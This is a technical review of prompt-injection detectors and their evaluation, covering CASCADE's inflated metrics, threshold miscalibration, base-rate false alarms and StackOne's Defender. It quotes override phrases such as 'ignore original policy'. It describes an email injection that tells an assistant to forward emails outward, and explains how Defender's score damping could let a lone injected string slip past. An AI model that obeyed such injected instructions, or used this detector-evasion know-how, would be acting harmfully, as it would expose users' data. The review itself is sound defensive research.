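CASCADE checks each text with pattern rules and with BGE-small, an embedding model used without fine-tuning. The embedding stage compares the text with 565 reference examples of attacks and benign requests and turns the similarities into a risk score. A final stage combines this score with the output of the rules and allows the text, blocks it or refers it to a human. An optional language model can review doubtful cases. The decisions below were made without it.

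| Decision | Malicious texts | Benign texts |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed | 182 | 1,343 |
| Referred to a human | 3,269 | 155 |
| Blocked | 28 | 23 |

If a referral counts as a detection, CASCADE has a recall of 94.77% and a false-positive rate of 11.70%. If only blocking counts, the same run has a recall of 0.80% and a false-positive rate of 1.51%. Reporting the recall from the first calculation with the false-positive rate from the second would greatly overstate the detector's performance.

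CASCADE referred 68.5% of the texts to a human. That share would be lower in ordinary use, because 70% of the test texts are attacks. CASCADE referred about 10% of the benign texts, which is probably a better guide to the workload when attacks are rare, but even that workload would be heavy.

The blocked texts provide little information about the embedding stage. A filter meant for the host application's responses blocked all 23 benign ones, because CASCADE had mistakenly run it on the first 100 characters of the input. The filter blocked a question about resetting a forgotten password, apparently because of the word "password". Of the 28 attacks that CASCADE blocked, 24 were among the first 48 texts, which it processed while a component that adjusts the thresholds was still warming up. When some of the same attacks appeared again later, CASCADE referred them instead of blocking them.

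The collection made the test easier because most of its texts have fixed wrappers that reveal the label. The wrappers imitate an exchange between a user and a tool, and the four malicious ones contain phrases such as "hidden instruction" and "ignore original policy", while the benign one is neutral. A rule based only on the wrapper catches 72.8% of all attacks with no false alarms. CASCADE's engine of 93 patterns, run alone, catches 61.1% and flags 6.1% of the benign texts.

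Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş found that adding wrappers to the same texts raised detection and reduced false alarms. The rise in detection is partly legitimate, since a malicious wrapper adds another attack. The drop in false alarms is harder to justify, because a neutral sentence before a harmless question shouldn't make the question safer. On distinct texts without wrappers, CASCADE had a recall of 85.8% and a false-positive rate of 21.1%.

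Another problem was that nearly three-quarters of the reference examples were also in the test collection, so the embedding stage sometimes compared a text with itself. Removing the shared texts hardly changed overall recall, but it also made the test easier, because most of them had no wrapper and were therefore harder to catch. The effect of the overlap is clearer among attacks without wrappers, where CASCADE caught 92.4% of those in the reference set and 83.2% of the others.

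Several of these findings correct earlier versions of the same paper. Version 1 gave the rule engine's results as those of the whole system and ranked CASCADE against other defences that its developers had never run on the same texts. Version 2 fixed both errors but introduced others:

- It described the rule engine, the pipeline and the pipeline with a language model as a series in which each step adds a component. The pipeline in fact contains a different rule engine, so the improvement from the first step can't be credited to the embeddings.
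- It stated that the response filter had not affected any text.
- It took a group of "synthetic" texts for original material, although almost all of them were wrapped copies.
- It concluded that the overlap with the reference set had not inflated the results.

Even the corrected figures are optimistic, because Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş developed CASCADE on these 5,000 texts and had no separate test set.

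### Confident misses and misplaced thresholds

*Confidently Wrong* tests whether ProtectAI v2 and two sizes of Prompt Guard 2 give uncertain scores to unfamiliar attacks, which would let an operator pick those attacks out for a person to check. The paper sets each detector's threshold so that 1% of ordinary prompts score above it, then applies the same threshold to other kinds of text.

| Test texts | ProtectAI v2, attacks missed | ProtectAI v2, benign flagged | Prompt Guard 2 (86M), attacks missed | Prompt Guard 2 (86M), benign flagged |
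|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injections and ordinary prompts | 55% | 1% | 53% | 1% |
| Jailbreaks and ordinary prompts | 14% | 1% | 1% | 17% |
| Documents, some with scams or misinformation inserted | 65% | 40% | 22% | 15% |
| Documents, some with an instruction that changes the answer's form | 69% | 40% | 69% | 15% |

The instructions in the last row tell the model, for example, to reply in emoji or in another language. The smaller Prompt Guard 2, with 22 million weights, missed 97% of them.

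The detectors gave the attacks they missed an average probability of being benign of at least 0.99, whatever the kind of attack. This follows largely from the thresholds, which are between 0.004 and 0.028. A missed attack must score below the threshold, so for the larger Prompt Guard 2 its probability of being benign has to be above 0.996. Missed attacks scored about 0.001 to 0.007 on average, in some cases far below the threshold, which is stronger evidence that the detectors were confident in their mistakes. Sending texts with middling scores to a person would not have caught these attacks.

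A common measure of calibration did not reveal the problem. It groups texts by score, compares the average score in each group with the actual share of attacks, and averages the differences. For the larger Prompt Guard 2 on documents with scams or misinformation, this error was a low 0.062, but a detector that scored every text 0 would have an error of only 0.072, because the test has 60 attacks and 778 benign documents. For the attacks alone, *Confidently Wrong* reports an error of 0.907, so their average score was about 0.09. This larger error reflects weak detection as much as poor calibration, because a detector that can't separate rare attacks from benign texts should give both low scores.

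A threshold can fail on new text because the scores have shifted to a different scale or because they no longer rank attacks above benign texts. A Qwen model acting as a judge had the first problem. It had an AUROC of 0.91 on the instructions that change the answer's form but missed 80% of them at the old threshold. It flagged only 0.1% of benign documents, so a lower threshold would have helped. ProtectAI v2 had the second problem, which only different training could fix. Its AUROC on the same attacks was 0.42, worse than chance, and it missed 99% of them even with its threshold reset to flag 1% of the benign documents.

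A detector's scores can shift when only the benign text changes. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) tested detectors that read a model's internal states, with thresholds set on 200 curated prompts for a false-positive rate of 5%. With so few prompts, chance could have raised the rate to about 9%, but most combinations of detector and model exceeded 9% on real users' prompts. Text length can also shift the scores. To target the same false-positive rate, the detector in *Defusing Explosive Prompts* needed a threshold of 0.90 for emails cut to 100 words and 0.94 for complete emails.

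The best threshold can differ between training runs. For *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim fine-tuned the same DeBERTa encoder five times on the same data, changing only the random seed, and chose the threshold with the highest validation F1 each time. The five thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.904, while the F1 scores on the ordinary test set stayed within about 0.002 of each other. Most of the model's scores on familiar texts are presumably close to 0 or 1, so almost any threshold works. The threshold could matter a great deal on unfamiliar texts, where more scores fall in between.

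*Gate AI* (2026) describes a way to check whether one threshold suits several sources. For each source, the check finds the threshold that would give the same false-positive rate, then compares these thresholds with the single one in use. If they are far apart, the single threshold is wrong for some sources.

### Checks for a credible evaluation

Static test sets, however varied, do not measure how a detector performs against an attacker who adapts to it. For the performance that they can measure, the failures above call for these checks:

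- Hold out whole datasets, if possible one of attacks and one of benign texts together. The Llama classifier's AUROC of 0.996 fell to 0.912 on datasets it had not seen.
- Test a baseline that reads only the packaging of each text. In CASCADE's collection, the wrappers alone gave away 73% of the attacks.
- Keep copies, paraphrases and texts from one template in the same split, and look for overlap with reference examples within each kind of text. The overall figures hid CASCADE's nine-point advantage on attacks that it already had on file.
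- Search a released detector's training data for the benchmark, and include outputs from the agent's own tools in the test. PIGuard's 95% on BIPIA became 2% on AgentDojo.
- Take some of the hard negatives from a source that supplied none for training, since the false alarms in *PIDS-Bench* disappeared only on prompts like the added ones.
- Fix the threshold before the test and report both error rates for every source. A threshold that gave ProtectAI v2 1% false alarms on prompts gave it 40% on documents.
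- Repeat the training with several random seeds and publish the threshold from each run, because a stable F1 can hide thresholds as far apart as 0.01 and 0.904.
- Count allowed, referred and blocked texts separately. CASCADE's false-positive rate was 11.7% or 1.5% depending on how its developers counted referrals.
- Publish the decision on each text, along with the score and threshold behind it. It took a comparison of individual records to discover that CASCADE's tests had used two different rule engines.

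## Deployed use and the cost of false alarms

A classifier in live use reads mostly benign text, so even a low false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than genuine ones. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one text in 1,000 is malicious and that a classifier has the error rates of MCP-Guard's fine-tuned E5, a recall of 93.5% and a false-positive rate of 2.25%. Out of 100,000 texts, 100 are malicious, and the classifier catches about 93.5 of them. It also flags 2.25% of the 99,900 benign texts, or about 2,248. The share of alarms that are genuine is

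$$\frac{93.5}{93.5 + 2{,}248} \approx 4\%$$

With the same recall, a false-positive rate of 0.2% would produce about 200 false alarms, and 32% of all alarms would be genuine.

Agents also read many texts per task. The last column of the table gives the chance of at least one false alarm in a task with 20 benign tool results, such as emails, assuming the errors are independent.

| False-positive rate | False alarms per 100,000 texts | Alarms that are genuine | Tasks with a false alarm |
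|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25% | 2,248 | 4% | 37% |
| 0.2% | 200 | 32% | 4% |
| 0.02% | 20 | 82% | 0.4% |

False alarms probably cluster. If a classifier flags a setting that appears in every employee record from one system, every task that reads those records fails, while tasks that use other systems run normally.

Attacks may be rarer than one in 1,000. Cisco, which sells AI security products, says they usually make up less than 0.1% of traffic. At a rate of one in 10,000, fewer than 5% of alarms would be genuine, even with a false-positive rate of 0.2%.

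Such low rates are also hard to measure. With $n$ benign texts and a true rate of $p$, the standard error of the measured rate is about $\sqrt{p/n}$. To know the rate to within half its value, with 95% confidence, two standard errors have to equal $p/2$:

$$2\sqrt{\frac{p}{n}} = \frac{p}{2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{16}{p}$$

This is the rule of thumb that Cisco recommends. For a rate of 0.2%, it requires 8,000 benign texts.

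### Recall when few false alarms are allowed

To account for this base-rate problem, *PromptShield* (January 2025) compared detectors at false-positive rates as low as 0.05%. Earlier work had mostly reported AUROC or results at a single threshold. The researchers fine-tuned several models on 20,000 texts, then tested them and five released detectors on about 24,000 texts from other datasets. The table gives recall at each false-positive rate.

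| Detector | AUROC | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 94.8% | 87.8% | 65.3% | 47.5% |
| Fine-tuned DeBERTa | 0.976 | 43.2% | 40.5% | 31.5% | no usable threshold |
| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 16.3% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| Prompt Guard | 0.874 | 12.8% | 12.4% | 9.4% | 1.5% |

AUROC is a poor predictor of how many attacks a model catches at a 1% false-alarm limit. DeBERTa's AUROC of 0.976 looks close to Llama's 0.998, but DeBERTa catches fewer than half as many attacks at that limit. InjecGuard has a lower AUROC than Prompt Guard but catches more attacks at the same limit.

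If one text in 1,000 is malicious, the Llama detector with a 1% false-positive limit catches 95 attacks per 100,000 texts and raises 999 false alarms. With a 0.05% limit, it catches 48 attacks and raises 50 false alarms. The stricter limit catches about half as many attacks but removes 95% of the false alarms, and about half of the remaining alarms are genuine.

The results are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the thresholds on the test texts. They recommend that later studies choose them on validation data instead. The strictest column depends on very few texts. If half of the test texts were benign, a false-alarm rate of 0.05% would mean six false alarms, but Cisco's rule would require 32,000 benign texts. The study also excludes function calling, so it contains no tool results from a working agent.

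*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* later applied the same kind of test to an embedding classifier. It trained several detectors on the same 694 prompts and tested them on harmful requests and ordinary instructions from unseen datasets. Logistic regression on frozen BGE-small embeddings had an AUROC of 0.83, close to the 0.87 of a fine-tuned RoBERTa, but at a 1% false-positive rate it caught 18.7% of the attacks while RoBERTa caught 43.6%. The two encoders also differ in size and pretraining, so fine-tuning may not explain the whole gap.

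Other work has tried to keep the false-positive rate where the operator set it after a model is updated. Retraining changes the scale of a model's scores, so a threshold that flagged one benign request in 1,000 might flag one in 200 after an update. Cisco's method, in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (2026), converts each new model's raw scores to a fixed scale on which a given score always corresponds to the same false-positive rate. The method needs only benign samples, which are plentiful and change more slowly than attacks.

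The benign samples used to set a detector's threshold have to resemble live traffic. In *Beyond AUROC*, thresholds set on curated benign samples for a 5% false-positive rate gave one detector a rate of 11.6% to 27.2% on real users' prompts. Thresholds set on one collection of real users' prompts transferred better to another such collection.

### StackOne's Defender

StackOne sells Defender, a filter for tool results that applies pattern rules and then a MiniLM encoder fine-tuned to detect prompt injection. Most of the details below come from the company itself. StackOne's *The Leading Prompt Injection Defense* states that Defender runs by default in every StackOne connector, the software that links an agent to a service such as Gmail or Workday. Defender is also open source, and Pydantic's *Prompt Injection Defender* describes an add-on that uses it in another company's agent framework.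 Operators of the hosted version can choose whether Defender logs its verdict, removes risky content or blocks the result. The open-source package does not block results unless the developer enables blocking.

In *Detection Isn't the Hard Part*, Dingeto reports that version 0.5.8 of the classifier flagged and blocked about 7% of 940 benign payloads from human-resources, recruiting and sales systems. One false alarm was on "restrictAbsenceEdit", a configuration field in Workday, and another was on "Delete Test Field", a label an administrator had typed. Both strings look like commands, and the classifier had been trained on too little business data to treat them as ordinary.

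StackOne's main remedy was to collect hard negatives from production. Each time the company found a new type of false alarm, it built a set of similar benign texts and retrained the model. The training data grew to include connector payloads, emails, text in other languages, and build logs and commit messages, where "kill" and "ignore" are routine words. Version 0.6.3, trained this way, flagged about 1.7% of the 940 payloads.

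The company then put a much smaller classifier in front of MiniLM to decide which fields to score. It skips about 45% of all fields, such as identifiers, timestamps and version strings. This reduced the false-positive rate to about 0.2% and the average time per payload from 83 to 45 milliseconds.

These rates correspond to roughly 66, 16 and 2 false positives out of 940 payloads. The fall from 66 to 16 is far too large to be chance, but with only two false positives, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.03% to 0.8%. In the example with one attack in 1,000, between a tenth and three-quarters of the alarms would then be genuine. For a newer version, StackOne reports nine false positives without the field filter and three with it, which is not meaningfully different from the earlier two.

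Dingeto does not report recall for the versions before and after these changes, so some of the improvement could come from lower scores on everything, including attacks. This partly happened when Kale and Vishwanath added matched benign examples to their probes. Dingeto also does not say whether StackOne kept the 940 payloads separate from the data it used for hard negatives, and both came from the company's connectors.

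The false-alarm rate varies on other data. Version 0.6.3 flagged about 0.1% of 10,000 samples from ChatML, a public set of conversations, but about 0.9% of the responses in ToolACE, a public dataset that resembles business software. The field filter made little difference to either figure. StackOne reports that a later version flags 5.6% of clean inputs in a public set of 65,000 texts. At that rate, if one text in 1,000 were an attack, fewer than 2% of alarms would be genuine, even if the classifier caught every attack. *Evaluation Results* reports that a detector from another project, tested on 144 unfamiliar tool results from an outside source, caught every attack but also flagged 43% of the benign results.

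According to StackOne, fields that the field filter skips still reach the agent, and the pattern rules check only fields with names such as `description` or `body`. An instruction in an `id` field could therefore go undetected if the filter mistook it for an identifier.

### Instructions meant for people

Some benign texts are instructions, such as an email that says "Forward this email to my CFO". To handle these, StackOne added a second classification head that estimates whether an instruction is legitimate and addressed to a person. Defender blocks a text only if the main head scores it at least 0.50 and the second head scores it below 0.64. The second head can cancel alarms but not raise them, so it cannot improve recall and may reduce it. It also gives attackers a reason to write as if to a colleague.

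Whether such an instruction is legitimate often depends on what the user asked for. In *AgentRedBench*, Dingeto and Leeney (2026) gave a different StackOne classifier the user's request along with the tool result. It caught every attack in their test and raised no false alarms. When they swapped the requests, however, it flagged 80% of benign results paired with a request from an attack scenario, because it had learned to recognise those requests. Adding swapped pairs to the training data removed this shortcut, but the classifier then ignored the request altogether. They conclude that an encoder small enough for this use can't compare the request with the result, which is a broad conclusion to draw from one architecture and one dataset.

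The same study found that labelling every result from an attacked connector as malicious can teach the classifier a shortcut. In data from agents' runs, a quarter to a half of the examples labelled this way are bare confirmations or error messages with no injection in them, so the classifier learns to flag results with that shape. Dingeto and Leeney therefore labelled a result malicious only if it was longer than 120 characters and came from a call that carried the attacker's text.

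### One hidden instruction among fifty strings

Dingeto explains in *Training a 22MB Prompt Injection Classifier* that Defender scores each string in a tool result separately. Because an attack can be spread over two or three sentences, Defender groups a string's neighbouring sentences into chunks and keeps the highest chunk score.

In a payload with hundreds of strings, a harmless one such as "Please select your highest level of education" can score high, so Defender lowers the overall score when only a few strings look suspicious. It lowers the score considerably if one string in 50 looks suspicious, but hardly at all if ten do. Dingeto justifies this by saying that real injections raise the scores of several strings.

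An outsider who emails the user controls only one message in the inbox, and often needs only one sentence in it. Lebedel's *Indirect Prompt Injection Defense for MCP Tools*, StackOne's own technical guide, opens with an email containing an invisible instruction for the assistant to forward a summary of recent emails to an outside address. In a listing of 50 messages, that instruction could be the only suspicious string, and the damping treats a single suspicious string among many as a probable false alarm.

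Dingeto doesn't publish the formula, so the numbers in this example are made up. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and Defender multiplies the highest score by 0.5 when only one string in 50 is suspicious. An injection that scores 0.99 would drop to 0.495 and pass. With a multiplier of 0.7, an injection would have to score about 0.72 to be flagged. The same email might well be flagged when the agent opens it alone, because it would be one string among a few. An attacker who knew the rule would want the instruction to appear once, in a result with as many harmless fields as possible.

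Two other parts of Defender reduce the problem. The pattern rules remove obvious markers such as "SYSTEM:" regardless of the damping. The field filter skips some harmless strings. If it skips 45% of them, the injection is one of about 28 strings instead of one of 50. A plainly worded injected request in a long listing would still be at risk of being missed.

On a public benchmark, the complete pipeline scored slightly lower than the classifier alone, which Dingeto attributes to calibration on business data. This comparison doesn't measure how much the damping reduces recall in long results. StackOne could measure this by inserting the same attacks into payloads of 1, 10, 50 and 200 strings and reporting recall for each size.

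### Tests from outside the company

That benchmark is AgentShield, a set of 537 test cases with a public leaderboard, where Defender has an overall score of 79.8. Defender caught 92.7% of the prompt injections, 83.8% of the attempts at tool abuse and 68.9% of the jailbreaks. It also flagged 18 of 65 legitimate requests, or 28%.

This is consistent with the 0.2%, because the legitimate requests concern subjects such as security education, medicine and fiction, and look little like an employee record. But it suggests that a low false-positive rate on tool results won't carry over if a developer uses Defender to screen users' messages. StackOne reports a score of 87.8 for a later version, tested in September 2026.

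AgentShield's maintainers are independent of StackOne, but they have a stake in the results because they also make AgentGuard, the product at the top of the leaderboard. StackOne has also published a comparison of Defender with four other detectors. It calls this an independent evaluation, but it ran the tests itself, and one of the three datasets had supplied training data for Defender. None of these tests measures false alarms on business tool results, which is what the 0.2% figure refers to.

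### How many weights to change

StackOne and the developers of MCP-Guard came to opposite conclusions about fine-tuning. Dingeto compared encoders trained on about 9,000 examples.

| Encoder | Weights | AgentShield score |
|---|---|---|
| E5-small | 33 million | 80.6 |
| BGE-small | 33 million | 80.2 |
| MiniLM | 22 million | 79.8 |
| E5-base | 110 million | 48.3 |
| MPNet | 110 million | 46.9 |

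Dingeto attributes this to the larger encoders memorising the training set. Even MiniLM overfitted when StackOne trained all its weights, so badly that it would have had to flag almost everything to catch real attacks. StackOne therefore limited how much of the encoder could change during training, but did not publish the details. Xing and colleagues, however, trained every weight of E5 on about 4,200 tool descriptions and reached 96% accuracy.

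Both results could be true of the same model, because memorised phrases would help on MCP-Guard's random test split but much less on AgentShield's cases, which come from a separate collection.

The two scores also measure different things. AgentShield takes a weighted geometric mean over its attack categories and speed, then subtracts a penalty of $40 f^{1.3}$, where $f$ is the false-positive rate on legitimate requests. (The published figures for Defender and two other detectors fit this formula if the legitimate requests count only in the penalty.) E5-base and MPNet scored lower than a fast detector that flagged every text, which would get $100 - 40 = 60$. But one weak category can pull down a geometric mean. ProtectAI's detector catches 77% of the prompt injections and flags only three of the 65 legitimate requests, but it scores 51.4 because it catches just 12.5% of the tool abuse. A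 badly placed threshold could have a similar effect. Without results by category or an AUROC, scores below 50 don't establish that the larger encoders memorised their training data.

Dingeto's claim that encoders with 110 million weights are too large for this amount of data looks doubtful. *PromptShield* trained every weight of its models on 20,000 texts, and a FLAN-T5 model with 223 million weights caught 70.7% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate, while one with 61 million caught 7.6%. Dingeto and Leeney's later work at StackOne also counts against the claim. They fine-tuned a DeBERTa model with 142 million weights on 2,823 tool results, using what they call a standard recipe. On four connectors absent from the training data, it caught 132 of 133 attacks and flagged none of 110 realistic benign results.

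Their test was easier than AgentShield because the same two language models wrote both the training and test attacks. On attacks written by models from two other companies, recall was 85.5% and 90.0%. There were only 110 benign results, so the true false-positive rate could be as high as 2.7%. Still, an encoder that had only memorised its training set would not produce these results.

*PromptShield* offers further, indirect support for limiting which weights change. It used low-rank adaptation for its Llama models, and the 8-billion-weight version caught 62.0% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate after training on 1,000 texts. A very large model can evidently learn from few examples if most of its weights stay fixed. However, the study didn't compare this with training all the weights of the same model, so it can't show that doing so would have been worse.

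One experiment could settle most of this. It would adapt E5-small and E5-base, which share a pretraining method, in three ways: training a head on the frozen encoder, low-rank adaptation, and training every weight. Each version would train on the same 1,000, 9,000 and 50,000 texts, with several random seeds and early stopping. The experiment would then test every version on a random split and on tool results from sources absent from training, using thresholds set on separate benign tool results to give false-positive rates of 1% and 0.1%.

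If StackOne is right about overfitting, the fully trained E5-base should do well on the random split and poorly on the new sources, and more training data should narrow the gap. If the model's AgentShield score came from a misplaced threshold, most of the gap should disappear once each model has its own threshold. If full fine-tuning still has the best recall on the new sources at 9,000 texts, the main reasons to restrict it would be the larger model's size and speed.
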